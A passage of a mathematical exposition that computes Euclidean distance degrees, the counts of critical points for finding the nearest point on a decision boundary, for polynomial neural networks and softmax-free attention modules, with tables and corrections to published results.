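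The sum in brackets is the degree of a curve, the set of points x at which x − u is parallel to ∇B. The boundary has degree d, so it meets a curve of degree e in at most de points. We can find e by counting the directions in which the curve goes to infinity. *The Euclidean Distance Degree of Fermat Hypersurfaces* (Lee, 2014) does this for sums of pure powers. With B = x₁^d + … + x_n^d − 1 and d ≥ 3, a direction counts if (x₁^(d−1), …, x_n^(d−1)) is a multiple of (x₁, …, x_n), which means that x_i^(d−2) has the same value for every non-zero coordinate. If j coordinates are non-zero, scaling the first of them to 1 leaves d − 2 possible values for each of the other j − 1. Adding up over all choices of non-zero coordinates gives the sum in brackets. For two inputs and d = 3, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so e = 3 and the total is 3 · 3 = 9.

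A hypersurface attains the bound if it meets three conditions:

- It has no singular points.
- It has no singular points at infinity either, so T and its gradient are never both zero except at the origin.
- At infinity, it is nowhere tangent to the quadric x₁² + … + x_n² = 0.

The last condition generalises the exclusion of x² + y² = 0 for curves. Draisma and colleagues give an example with four inputs that violates it. The hypersurface x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ − x₁ − 1 = 0 has ED degree 4 instead of 8. Replacing x₁x₄ by 2x₁x₄ raises the ED degree to 8. The matrix A of the first polynomial has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, each twice, while that of the second has four distinct eigenvalues. So the repeated eigenvalues of the previous section are the quadratic case of tangency at infinity.

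A Fermat hypersurface, x₁^d + … + x_n^d = 1, can also violate this condition. For x⁶ + y⁶ = 1 the highest terms are divisible by x² + y², and Lee's formula gives 34 instead of 36. The shortfall disappears if the powers have generic coefficients:

λ₁x₁^d + … + λ_n x_n^d = C

The gradient of the polynomial defining this scaled Fermat hypersurface is zero only at the origin, so the hypersurface has no singular points if C ≠ 0. A critical point lost at infinity would be a direction with λ_i x_i^(d−2) = μ for every non-zero coordinate and with λ₁x₁^d + … + λ_n x_n^d = 0. Substituting the first equation into the second gives μ(x₁² + … + x_n²) = 0, and μ is not zero, so the squares must add up to zero. But for d ≥ 3 and a given μ, the first equation allows only finitely many values for each non-zero x_i², which depend on λ_i. For generic coefficients, no combination of these values adds up to zero,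 so no critical points are lost and the count is the full generic one. For d = 2, the same follows from the theorem on quadratic boundaries. Lee proved the corresponding result for projective hypersurfaces.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer of h units, the score difference is

B(x) = α₁(w₁·x + b₁)^d + … + α_h(w_h·x + b_h)^d + β

This is far from a generic polynomial of degree d if h is small. Alexandr and colleagues proved that for generic weights the ED degree is nevertheless given by the generic formula, with n replaced by m, the smaller of n and h:

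d · (1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(m−1))

If h < n, the boundary is a cylinder. One can rotate the axes so that the hidden weight vectors lie in the space of the first h coordinates. B then does not depend on the other n − h coordinates, so ∇B has no component along them, and the critical equations imply that every critical point agrees with the input in those coordinates. This leaves a nearest-point problem in h dimensions, for a network with as many hidden units as inputs.

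If h ≥ n, it is enough to find a single network that attains the generic count. This follows from the parameter continuation theorem of Morgan and Sommese, which *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) presents as the basis of many homotopy methods. If a polynomial system depends polynomially on parameters, here the weights and the input, then the number of regular solutions (those at which the Jacobian is invertible) is the same for all generic parameters. *A short proof for the parameter continuation theorem* (2023) shows that this number is also the maximum over all parameters, so one example with N regular solutions proves that the generic system has at least N.

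In one suitable network, each of the first n hidden units raises a different input to the power d, and the other hidden units have output weight zero. The network's decision boundary is a scaled Fermat hypersurface, which attains the upper bound, so networks with generic weights attain it too.

Alexandr and colleagues skip this step in their proof for one hidden layer. They treat the boundary of a generic network as if it were a scaled Fermat hypersurface. For d ≥ 3, that would generally require perpendicular weight vectors and at most n hidden units, because only rotations, reflections and shifts of the coordinates preserve distances. The formula is still correct, and they use the one-example argument for deep networks.

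For d = 2 every term of the sum is 1, so the ED degree is 2m. For d = 3 it is 3(2^m − 1), and for d = 4 it is 2(3^m − 1):

| m | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 3,069 | 118,096 |
| 20 | 40 | 3,145,725 | about 7 × 10⁹ |
| 784 | 1,568 | about 3 × 10²³⁶ | about 2 × 10³⁷⁴ |

The last row applies to greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels and at least 784 hidden units. With a squaring activation, finding every critical point means finding the roots of one polynomial of degree 1,568. With a cubing activation, there are too many critical points for any computer to list, although most of them are usually complex. Reducing the hidden layer to 20 units lowers the cubic count to about three million for the same images.

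In the formula given by Alexandr and colleagues, the ED degree grows linearly with the width of the network when d = 2. When d ≥ 3, it grows exponentially only while the hidden layer is narrower than the input. For example, a cubic network with ten inputs has an ED degree of 93 with five hidden units, 3,069 with ten, and still 3,069 with a thousand. Exponential growth without limit requires the number of inputs and the width to increase together. The formula therefore doesn't support their comment that the difficulty of exact verification grows exponentially with width even if the number of inputs stays fixed.

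### Deep networks with wide layers

A network with s hidden layers has a boundary of degree D = d^s. Alexandr and colleagues proved that if every hidden layer has at least n units, generic weights give the full count for that degree:

D · (1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)^(n−1))

This is not obvious, because a deep network produces only special polynomials of degree D. The proof again needs just one example. In each hidden layer, let the first n units form n separate chains: unit j takes its input only from unit j of the layer before, with weight 1 and no bias. The first layer turns x_j into x_j^d, the second into x_j^(d²), and the last into x_j^D. If the output weights are generic, the boundary is

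λ₁x₁^D + … + λ_n x_n^D = C

which is a scaled Fermat hypersurface of degree D. It attains the upper bound, so by the parameter continuation theorem generic networks of the same architecture do as well.

The count therefore depends only on D and n. Two wide layers of squares have the same ED degree as one wide layer of fourth powers, so the last column of the table above also applies to them, with m = n. With squares, the count grows slowly only in networks with one hidden layer. For 784 inputs, adding a second wide layer raises it from 1,568 to about 2 × 10³⁷⁴.

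### A layer with a single unit

The opposite extreme is a network whose first hidden layer has at least n units, while every later hidden layer has only one. Everything the later layers receive is then a single number, P(x), where P is a polynomial of degree d. They apply a polynomial G in one variable, of degree d^(s−1), so the boundary is

Δα · G(P(x)) + Δβ = 0

where Δα and Δβ are the differences between the two classes' output weights and biases. For generic weights, the equation G(t) = −Δβ/Δα has d^(s−1) distinct complex roots t₁, t₂, and so on. The boundary splits into that many separate hypersurfaces, P(x) = t_j. Each is the boundary of a network with one wide hidden layer, so its ED degree is given by the generic formula for degree d. Since ED degrees add up over separate pieces, the total is

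D · (1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1))

The terms in brackets contain d, and D appears only in the factor in front of them. Alexandr and colleagues consider a network with two inputs, hidden layers of two, one and one units, and squaring as the activation. Its boundary has degree 8 and consists of four conics, each with ED degree 4, for a total of 16. A generic curve of degree 8 has ED degree 64. The difference is much larger for images. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers that use squaring, reducing the second layer to one unit lowers the count from about 2 × 10³⁷⁴ to 3,136.

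Even this count includes pieces that a verifier can ignore. P has real coefficients, so P(x) is real for every real input x, and a piece P(x) = t_j with non-real t_j contains no real points. If d is odd, each layer can be inverted in exactly one real way, so exactly one root t_j is real, however deep the network is. For example, a cubic network with ten inputs and hidden layers of ten, one and one units has a boundary with nine pieces and an ED degree of 27,621. A verifier can first compute the one real root and then search only the corresponding piece, which has 3,069 critical points. If d is even, each one-unit layer has at most two real inverses, so at most 2^(s−1) pieces can have real points. There may be none, in which case the boundary is empty.

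A classifier with such a low count is also less flexible. All parts of its boundary are level sets of the same polynomial P, so the later layers can only determine which level sets make up the boundary.

### Widths in between

Neither formula applies if some hidden layer after the first has more than one unit but fewer than n. Alexandr and colleagues computed the count for eight deep networks with a narrow layer. The table compares these counts with the count for one-unit layers, a lower bound, and the count for wide layers, an upper bound.

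| Inputs | Hidden widths | d | D | Lower bound | Computed ED degree | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 9 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 81 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

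The lower bound holds because a wider network, with some weights set to zero, can compute any function that a narrower one can. By the parameter continuation theorem, widening a layer therefore never reduces the generic count.

The network with widths 2 and 3 is the only one that reaches its upper bound. Its first hidden layer has two units, so its boundary is a cylinder over a plane curve of degree 9. Treated as a network with two inputs, it is wide in every layer, so its ED degree is exactly 9² = 81. (The bounds in that row are for two inputs.) Swapping the two layers raises the count to 333, because a narrow second layer does not reduce the dimension of the problem as a narrow first layer does.

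Deep networks with one-unit layers have lower counts because their boundaries split into pieces. Alexandr and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the lower counts often found in deep networks generally, but with two or more units the boundary is typically a single smooth piece. The missing critical points in the other seven rows are due to singular points at infinity.

Take two hidden layers, the first with n units and the second with n − 1. The score difference is

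B = α₁P₁^d + … + α_(n−1)P_(n−1)^d + β

where each P_j is a polynomial of degree d. Let p_j be the terms of degree d in P_j. In any direction where all the p_j are zero, the highest-degree part of B and its gradient are both zero, so the boundary has a singular point at infinity. Requiring n − 1 polynomials of degree d to be zero leaves d^(n−1) complex directions. With n units in the second layer there would be one more equation, and generically no direction would satisfy them all.

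How much each singular point costs follows from a theorem in topology. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2018), in *Euclidean distance degree of the multiview variety*, proved that the ED degree of a smooth variety is, up to sign, the Euler characteristic of the part outside a generic complex sphere. A singular point at infinity changes the Euler characteristic by its Milnor number, which is the number of simple critical points that it breaks up into after a small perturbation. Near each of the singular points, suitable coordinates turn the boundary into

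α₁t₁^d + … + α_(n−1)t_(n−1)^d + βz^D = 0

where z = 0 is the hyperplane at infinity. The Milnor number is (d − 1)^(n−1) · (D − 1) for this hypersurface and (d − 1)^(n−1) for its part at infinity. Both reduce the count, so each singular point costs D(d − 1)^(n−1) critical points, and all of them together cost

D · d^(n−1) · (d − 1)^(n−1)

For three inputs, widths 3 and 2, and squares, the product is 4 · 4 · 1 = 16, and 52 − 16 = 36. For the same widths and cubes, the product is 9 · 9 · 4 = 324, and 657 − 324 = 333. For four inputs and widths 4 and 3, the product is 4 · 8 · 1 = 32, and 160 − 32 = 128. All three match the computed values. The formula also agrees with the proved one for two inputs and a second layer of one unit, where both give d³.

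The same method reproduces the other four rows. With widths 3, 3 and 2, there are 16 singular points, and each lowers the number of critical points by 8. With widths 3, 2 and 2, there are only four, but they are more degenerate and each lowers the number by 72. For widths 4 and 2, and for 5 and 3, the singular points at infinity form a curve. The Euler characteristic of that curve replaces the number of points in the calculation, and the reductions are 96 and 224, respectively. This agreement makes it unlikely that the numerical solver missed any solutions.

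The calculation assumes that generic weights cause no further degeneracy at infinity, which would need a proof for each architecture. Alexandr and colleagues describe finding the exact ED degree of deep networks as an open problem in general. Computing the shortfall instead of the count may help. *Euclidean distance degree defect of singular projective varieties* (2026) studies a related shortfall for projective varieties, the gap between the ED degree and its value for a generic choice of distance. It notes that this gap is often much easier to compute than either number.

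### Does the size of the set of functions explain the count?

Alexandr and colleagues explain the intermediate counts differently. They argue that the count drops because the set of polynomials that a network can express has a much lower dimension than the space of all polynomials of degree D.

If the set has the same dimension as the whole space, a generic network gives a generic polynomial and the count is full. But the count can also be full when the dimension is low. For example, the polynomials λ₁x₁⁹ + λ₂x₂⁹ + λ₃x₃⁹ − C have only four coefficients, while the space of polynomials of degree at most 9 in three variables has dimension 220. A generic member of this family still has the full ED degree of 657.

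The same is true of actual networks. In *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied the dimension for networks without biases. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a constant c and dividing the weights out of it by c^d doesn't change the function, so each hidden unit makes one weight redundant. The expected dimension is therefore the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, or the dimension of the whole space if that is smaller. The true dimension is never higher, and the *defect* is the difference between them. Finkel and colleagues proved that if every layer before the output has at least two units, the defect is zero for all sufficiently large d. The value of d beyond which it stays zero is the *activation degree threshold*, which they bounded by a quadratic function of the largest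 hidden width.

A score difference needs only one output. With three inputs and one output, the expected dimension is 15 for hidden widths 3 and 3, and 12 for widths 3 and 2. The bound on the threshold is 121 in both cases, so these are the true dimensions for every d above 121. They stay fixed as d increases, while the dimension of the space of polynomials grows without limit, so both networks express a vanishing share of all polynomials. But with an output bias, the wider network has the full ED degree for every d. For the narrower one, subtracting the loss at infinity from the full count leaves d²(2d³ − 2d² + 1), which is 69% of the full count at d = 2, 51% at d = 3 and 18% at d = 10.

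## Random infinitely wide networks: how many critical points are real

The ED degree counts complex critical points, but only a real one can be the nearest adversarial example, and there can be far fewer real ones. With one input, for example, the boundary x¹⁰⁰ = 2 consists of 100 complex points, of which two are real. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* reports an experiment on a nearest-point problem for matrices, where the problem has 39 complex critical points. Among the 1,005 runs with two local minima, 805 had five real critical points, 190 had seven and 10 had nine.

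A low real count does not make homotopy continuation faster, but it can help methods that search only among real inputs.

The number of real critical points changes with the weights and the input, and even its maximum can be hard to find. *On the Distance to Discriminants and Osculating Varieties* (2026) poses as an open problem whether all the critical points can be real for one family of distance functions. The average over random weights is easier to study. For networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues found this average exactly for one input and bounded it for several.

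### The Gaussian limit

Their random network has the score difference

B(x) = (α₁(w₁·x + b₁)^d + … + α_h(w_h·x + b_h)^d)/√h

The numbers α_j and b_j are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the n entries of each w_j are normal with variance 1/n. There is no output bias. Dividing by √h keeps the variance of B(x) the same for every width h.

At a fixed input x, B(x) is a sum of h independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal one as h grows. The same holds jointly for the values at several inputs, so in the limit B is a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its mean is zero, so the covariance between B(x) and B(y) determines its distribution and that of its derivatives.

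### Counting zeros on average

The Kac–Rice formula, which Mark Kac and Stephen Rice developed in the 1940s, gives the expected number of zeros of a random function. Suppose that a function g of one variable crosses zero with slope g′. Near the crossing, g lies between −ε and ε on an interval of length about 2ε/|g′|. Multiplying this length by |g′|/(2ε) gives 1, however steep the crossing is. Adding up such contributions, averaging over the random function and letting ε shrink to zero gives the expected number of zeros per unit length at x:

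(probability density of g(x) at 0) × (average of |g′(x)| when g(x) = 0)

The formula simplifies for a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, because the constant variance makes g(x) and g′(x) independent. The first factor is then 1/√(2π), and the second is √(2/π) times the standard deviation of g′(x). Their product is the standard deviation of g′(x) divided by π.

### The exact answer for one input

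With one input, the boundary is a set of isolated points. Each is a critical point, so the number of real critical points is the number of real zeros of B, a polynomial with d complex zeros.

The covariance of B(x) and B(y) is the average of X^d · Y^d, where X = wx + b and Y = wy + b for a single random hidden unit. These two variables have variances 1 + x² and 1 + y² and covariance 1 + xy. By a theorem of Isserlis, the average of a product of such variables is a sum over all ways of dividing the factors into pairs, and each pair contributes its covariance. If i pairs consist of two copies of X, then i pairs must consist of two copies of Y, and the other d − 2i pairs are mixed. The covariance is therefore

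K(x, y) = Σ c_i (1 + x²)^i (1 + y²)^i (1 + xy)^(d−2i)

where i runs from 0 to d/2, rounded down, and c_i = (d!)²/(4^i (i!)² (d − 2i)!) is the number of such pairings. For d = 2, this is (1 + x²)(1 + y²) + 2(1 + xy)². When x = y, every pairing contributes (1 + x²)^d, and the number of pairings is (2d − 1)!! = 1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (2d − 1).

A change of variable now shortens the calculation. Put x = tan θ, with θ between −π/2 and π/2. Then

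wx + b = (w sin θ + b cos θ)/cos θ

The pair (w, b) has the same distribution after any rotation, so apart from the factor 1/cos θ, the hidden unit behaves the same at every angle. The correlation between X and Y is cos(θ − φ), where y = tan φ. Dividing B by its standard deviation does not move its zeros, and it gives a process g with variance 1 and covariance

R(cos(θ − φ)), where R(t) = Σ c_i t^(d−2i)/(2d − 1)!!

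Differentiating once in θ and once in φ, and then setting φ = θ, shows that the derivative of g has variance R′(1). This is the average of the exponent d − 2i over all pairings. To compute it, note that (d − 2i)c_i equals d² times the corresponding coefficient for degree d − 1. Those coefficients add up to (2d − 3)!!, so

R′(1) = d²(2d − 3)!!/(2d − 1)!! = d²/(2d − 1)

The expected number of zeros per unit of θ is therefore d/(π√(2d − 1)), the same at every angle. Since dθ = dx/(1 + x²), the expected number per unit of x is

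d/√(2d − 1) · 1/(π(1 + x²))

The angle covers an interval of length π, so the expected total is d/√(2d − 1), which is about √(d/2) for large d.

Edelman and Kostlan, in *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?*, describe the same kind of calculation geometrically. Each x corresponds to a point on a sphere. As x varies, the point traces a curve, and the expected number of zeros is the curve's length divided by π. They also show that this number depends strongly on the distribution of the coefficients. In Kac's original model, all coefficients are independent standard normals, and the expected number is about (2/π) log d + 0.63. In a model associated with Kostlan, the coefficient of x^i has variance equal to the binomial coefficient "d choose i", and the expected number is exactly √d.

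| d | Complex zeros | Real zeros, wide network | Real zeros, Kostlan's model | Real zeros, Kac's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.29 | 3.16 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.09 | 10 | 3.56 |

Kostlan's model has the covariance (1 + xy)^d, which is the i = 0 term in the network's covariance. Its exponent is always d, while the network's average exponent is about d/2. In both cases, the expected number of real zeros is the square root of the average exponent, so when d is large the network has on average about 1/√2 times as many real zeros as Kostlan's model.

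When d = 2, B has either two real zeros or none, so an average of 1.15 real zeros means that about 58% of networks have two boundary points. The other 42% have no boundary and assign every input to the same class.

The density of zeros, unlike the total count, also gives some information about the margin. The probability that a boundary point lies within r of the input 0 is at most the expected number of boundary points there, (2/π) · d/√(2d − 1) · arctan r. For r = 0.1, this bound is 7% when d = 2 and 15% when d = 10.

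### How wide is wide enough?

Alexandr and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 1,000 random networks with 20,000 hidden units, and report that the average number of real zeros agreed with it. For d = 2, an average over 1,000 networks has a standard error of about 0.03.

With one input, generic weights and no output bias, a network with h hidden units has at most h real boundary points, however large d is. Dividing B by (w₁x + b₁)^d makes its first term constant, and differentiating removes that term. The zeros of the derivative are those of a sum of h − 1 powers of degree d − 1. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has at most one fewer zero than B. (The theorem applies because the real line and the point at infinity form a circle, and removing the zero of w₁x + b₁ leaves a single interval.) After h − 1 such steps, a single power remains, and it has one zero. A network with five hidden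 units and d = 100 therefore has at most five real boundary points, fewer than the infinite-width average of 7.09.

The width at which the Gaussian limit becomes accurate also grows quickly with d. Most of the variance of (wx + b)^d comes from rare hidden units whose value before activation is around √(2d) standard deviations from zero. For d = 10, this is 4.5 standard deviations, and about one unit in 130,000 is farther from zero. For d = 100, it is 14 standard deviations, and fewer than one unit in 10⁴⁴ is farther from zero. No one could build a network wide enough to be close to the Gaussian limit for d = 100, so the value 7.09 is of theoretical interest only.

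### Several inputs

With n inputs, the Kac–Rice formula applies to the whole system of critical equations, in which the unknowns are x and the multiplier λ. The determinant of the system's Jacobian takes the place of the slope. Its absolute value is

|∇Bᵀ adj(I + λH) ∇B|

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of B, and adj denotes the adjugate matrix, whose entries are determinants of size n − 1 up to sign. Alexandr and colleagues proved this version for any sufficiently smooth random function that satisfies some technical conditions. The hard part is evaluating the integral over x and λ, because it contains an average over random second derivatives.

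For the infinitely wide network, bounding the integral instead gives an upper bound of C · d^(n/2) on the expected number of real critical points, where the constant C depends on n and the input u but not on d.

Their proof again starts by dividing B by its standard deviation, which changes λ but not the critical points. The rescaled function has a gradient of typical size √d and second derivatives of typical size d. They then expand the determinant and group its terms by the number m of second derivatives in each. A term with m second derivatives contributes at most a constant times d^((m+1)/2), and m is at most n − 1, so the largest contribution is of order d^(n/2). Finally, they show that the remaining integrals over x are finite, both near u and far from it.

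Intuitively, given the sizes of the derivatives, the boundary bends noticeably over distances of about 1/√d. A region of fixed size contains about d^(n/2) cells of that width, and each cell contributes a bounded number of critical points on average, which gives the exponent n/2.

For fixed n and large d, the ED degree grows like d^n, so the bound grows like its square root, d^(n/2). Alexandr and colleagues compare this with a law for random systems of polynomial equations. Edelman and Kostlan show that n independent equations of degree d in n unknowns, with coefficient variances as in Kostlan's model, have d^(n/2) real solutions on average, out of d^n complex ones. Michael Shub and Stephen Smale extended the law to equations of different degrees, for which the average is the square root of the product of the degrees. The critical equations are not independent, because they all contain the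 same random function B, so the law suggests the bound but does not imply it.

An upper bound also leaves open whether the average really grows this fast. For two inputs and u = (0, 0), the Kac–Rice integral has a closed form that settles the question. A boundary point is critical for this u if B has zero derivative in the direction that circles the origin, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. Write q for R′(1) = d²/(2d − 1), write r for R″(1) = d²(d − 1)²/((2d − 1)(2d − 3)), and let γ = q + 3r − q². For d ≥ 2, the expected number of real critical points is

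(2/π) · (√γ + q · artanh(√(1 − q/γ))/√(γ − q))

| d | ED degree | Expected real critical points | Square root of the ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.21 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.51 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 46.5 | 100 |

For large d, the expected number of real critical points is about 0.45d, so the bound has the right exponent for two inputs, at least at the origin. For d = 2, the average is below 2 because about 16% of these networks have an empty boundary. About 78% have two real critical points, and between 6% and 7% have all four.

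### Many inputs and a low degree

In practice, polynomial networks usually have a low degree and many inputs, whereas the theorem covers a fixed number of inputs n and a growing degree d. Since the theorem does not specify how C depends on n, it gives no usable number for an image classifier.

For quadratic networks with more than eight inputs, the bound is weaker than the one the ED degree already gives. When d = 1, the boundary is a hyperplane with exactly one critical point, so C must be at least 1. When d = 2, the bound is therefore at least 2^(n/2), while the ED degree is only 2n. When n = 10, for example, the bound is at least 32, but a generic data point has at most 20 critical points, even counting complex ones.

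For d ≥ 3, the ED degree of a wide network grows exponentially with n. A much smaller number of real critical points would help methods that search among real inputs, but the theorem neither establishes this nor rules it out. Answering the question would require an estimate of C, or a separate calculation with d fixed and n growing.

The result describes networks before training. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the data, and it moves the boundary to separate the classes, so a trained network is not a typical draw from the Gaussian process. For instance, 42% of random quadratic networks with one input have no boundary, but that rate should not be expected to hold after training. Alexandr and colleagues leave the average for deep networks and for attention as open problems.

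### Averaging over inputs instead of weights

A verifier usually has one trained network and many inputs to check, so the relevant average fixes the boundary and varies the input. Draisma and colleagues introduced this as the *average ED degree*, the expected number of real critical points for an input drawn from a given distribution. For the ellipse in the first section, it is about 3.05.

One can compute the average number of real critical points without solving the critical equations for each input. The method is to choose the critical point on the surface first, then an input on the line perpendicular to the surface at that point. A change of variables turns the average into an integral over such pairs. For the ellipse, numerical integration took 0.2 seconds, while solving the equations for 100,000 random inputs took 38.7 seconds and gave only two correct decimal places.

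A square root also appears in an example from Draisma and colleagues. For the surface of k-th powers of linear forms in two variables, the average ED degree for normally distributed inputs is √(3k − 2). They point out that 3k − 2 is the ED degree of this kind of surface in general coordinates. But in the example's special coordinates, the ED degree can be lower. For k = 3, it is 3 instead of 7, and the average is √7, or about 2.65. On average, nearly 90% of the critical points are therefore real, so a square-root formula does not always mean that real critical points are rare.

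The average ED degree depends on the input distribution as well as on the surface. The cardioid has ED degree 3, and its average ED degree is about 2.84 for standard normal inputs, but other distributions can give any value between 1 and 3. For a classifier, the natural choice is the distribution of the inputs it will receive, and those inputs may lie mostly on one side of the ED discriminant.

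## Attention without softmax: counts found by computation

The layers so far multiply their inputs by fixed weights. An attention module, the central component of transformer language models, also multiplies parts of its input by one another. In one simplified form of attention, the output is a cubic polynomial in the input, so the decision boundary has an ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues computed this degree for a range of small modules and found fewer critical points than a generic cubic has. They give no general formula, but a hand calculation explains several of the smallest counts.

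### The module and its boundary

The input is a sequence of t vectors x₁, …, x_t, called tokens, with d coordinates each. (Here d is the token dimension, not the degree of an activation function.) The module computes a score x_nᵀAx_j for every pair of tokens, where A is a d × d matrix of rank at most a. The output at position j is a weighted sum of the value vectors Vx₁, …, Vx_t, which have d′ coordinates each. The weights depend on the scores of the pairs that contain x_j.

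Standard attention computes the weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. Scores of 1 and 3 become weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. *Lightning* self-attention, which Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, trace to a 2021 paper by Schlag and colleagues, skips this step and uses the scores 1 and 3 themselves as weights. If the tokens are the columns of a matrix X, the whole output is

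VX(XᵀAX)

Every entry of this matrix is a sum of products of three input coordinates, two from a score and one from a value vector. Suppose that each class score is a weighted sum of the output entries plus a bias. The difference between two class scores is then

B(X) = T(X) + β

where all terms of T have degree 3 and β is a constant. The decision boundary of a two-class module is therefore a cubic hypersurface in N = dt dimensions. It is never empty, because T(−X) = −T(X), so B takes both signs unless T is zero everywhere.

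With softmax, B contains exponentials, so the boundary is generally not algebraic and has no ED degree. The two modules also behave differently on large inputs. Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. In lightning attention, doubling every token multiplies the output by eight. A count or margin for a lightning module therefore does not apply to a language model, which also combines many attention modules with other layers.

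### How far the counts fall below the generic cubic

A generic cubic hypersurface in N dimensions has ED degree 3(2^N − 1). The table compares this with the largest count that Alexandr and colleagues found for each N.

| Inputs N | Generic cubic | Largest count for attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 | 87% |
| 6 | 189 | 143 | 76% |
| 8 | 765 | 479 | 63% |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 | 58% |
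| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 | 38% |

When N increases from 9 to 10, the generic count doubles, but the largest count for attention rises by only 29%. Nine inputs can form three tokens of dimension three, while ten can only be split less evenly, for example into two tokens of dimension five.

The arrangement matters even more within a single row. With four inputs, the ED degree is 7 for four tokens of dimension one, at most 21 for one token of dimension four, and at most 39 for two tokens of dimension two.

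### Tokens of dimension one

If d = 1, then V and A act as single numbers and X is a row of t numbers, which we can treat as a vector x. The product XXᵀ is |x|², so the output is a multiple of |x|²x and the score difference has the form

B(x) = |x|²(w·x) + β

Rotating the axes and rescaling all inputs by the same factor turns the boundary into x(x² + |y|²) = 1, where x is now the coordinate along w and y is the vector of the other t − 1 coordinates. The critical equation for y is y(1 + 2λx) = v, where v is the corresponding part of the input. For a generic input, y is therefore a multiple of v, so the problem reduces to a plane for any number of tokens.

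In that plane, the boundary is a cubic curve, which has at most nine critical points. Its terms of degree 3 contain the factor x² + y², so two of the nine are at infinity, as happens for a circle. The input (−2, 0) shows that the other seven exist:

| Critical points | Number | Real | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 3 |
| (x, 0), with x a non-real cube root of 1 | 2 | no | – |
| (1/2, ±√7/2) | 2 | yes | 2.83 |
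| (−1/2, ±3i/2) | 2 | no | – |

This explains why the count Alexandr and colleagues found for these modules stayed at 7 as the number of tokens grew. The explanation requires at least two tokens, because with one token of dimension one, the boundary is x³ = 1 and the count is 3.

### A single token

With one token x, the output is Vx multiplied by the single score xᵀAx. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, describe exactly which cubics this produces: every product of a linear form and a quadratic form of rank at most 2a. If a = 1, the quadratic form is itself a product of two linear forms, so the boundary is

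(p·x)(q·x)(r·x) + β = 0

For d ≥ 3 and generic weights, the vectors p, q and r are independent. The boundary is then a cubic surface if d = 3, and a cylinder over a cubic surface in three dimensions if d > 3. The surface meets the plane at infinity in three lines, which cross in pairs at three singular points. Each crossing reduces the number of critical points by three, by the same calculation as for deep networks with a narrow layer, so the count is 21 − 9 = 12 for every d ≥ 3.

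Alexandr and colleagues give 12 as the value for every d ≥ 2. That cannot be right for d = 2, where the boundary is a plane cubic, which has at most 9 critical points. Three generic linear forms in the plane attain this maximum, so the correct value is 9.

A higher rank a raises the count, but not by much. If 2a ≥ d, the quadratic form can have full rank, and the same kind of calculation gives 6d − 3. For a token of dimension ten, that is 57, compared with 3,069 for a generic cubic in ten variables. A verifier can therefore list every critical point of a one-token module even when the token dimension is large.

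### Two tokens of dimension two

The largest count for N = 4 has a different explanation. Let p be a vector with two complex coordinates and take the tokens p and ip. Then

XXᵀ = ppᵀ + i²ppᵀ = 0

Because T(X) can be written in terms of XXᵀ, both T(X) and the sum of the squares of all four inputs are zero at this X. The boundary and the quadric where that sum is zero therefore share a line of points at infinity, with one point for each direction of p. The tokens p and −ip give a second line.

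The generic count of 45 requires that the boundary is nowhere tangent to this quadric at infinity. On each of the two lines, the condition for tangency is a cubic equation in the direction of p, which generically has three solutions. Each of these six tangencies reduces the number of critical points by one, so the count is 45 − 6 = 39, which matches the computation.

Rotating the two tokens into each other leaves XXᵀ unchanged, but mixing the coordinates within each token changes it. This is one reason the count depends on t and d separately, not just on their product.

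### Why a larger value dimension stops mattering

Alexandr and colleagues also observed that the count stops growing when the value dimension d′ is large enough. Let C be the d′ × t matrix of differences between the two classes' readout weights, and let M = CᵀV. Then

T(X) = tr(MXXᵀAX)

so V and C affect the boundary only through M, a t × d matrix of rank at most d′. Once d′ reaches the smaller of t and d, M can be any t × d matrix. Increasing d′ further adds parameters to the module but no new decision boundaries, so the generic ED degree stays the same.

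### Do missing monomials explain the lower counts?

A generic cubic contains every monomial of degree at most 3. An attention boundary has no terms of degree 1 or 2, and with three or more tokens it also lacks some of degree 3, so comparing the two may seem unfair. By a formula in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, the boundary for three tokens of dimension three contains 138 of the 165 possible monomials of degree 3. For a fixed token dimension, this share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens.

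There is a theory of ED degrees for such sparse polynomials. It uses the *Newton polytope*, the convex hull of the exponents that occur in a polynomial. Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock (2020), in *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume*, proved that the ED degree of a hypersurface whose equation has a constant term is at most the mixed volume of the Newton polytopes of its critical equations. (The mixed volume is a number that depends on several polytopes together.) For generic coefficients, the two are equal. One of their examples is the curve

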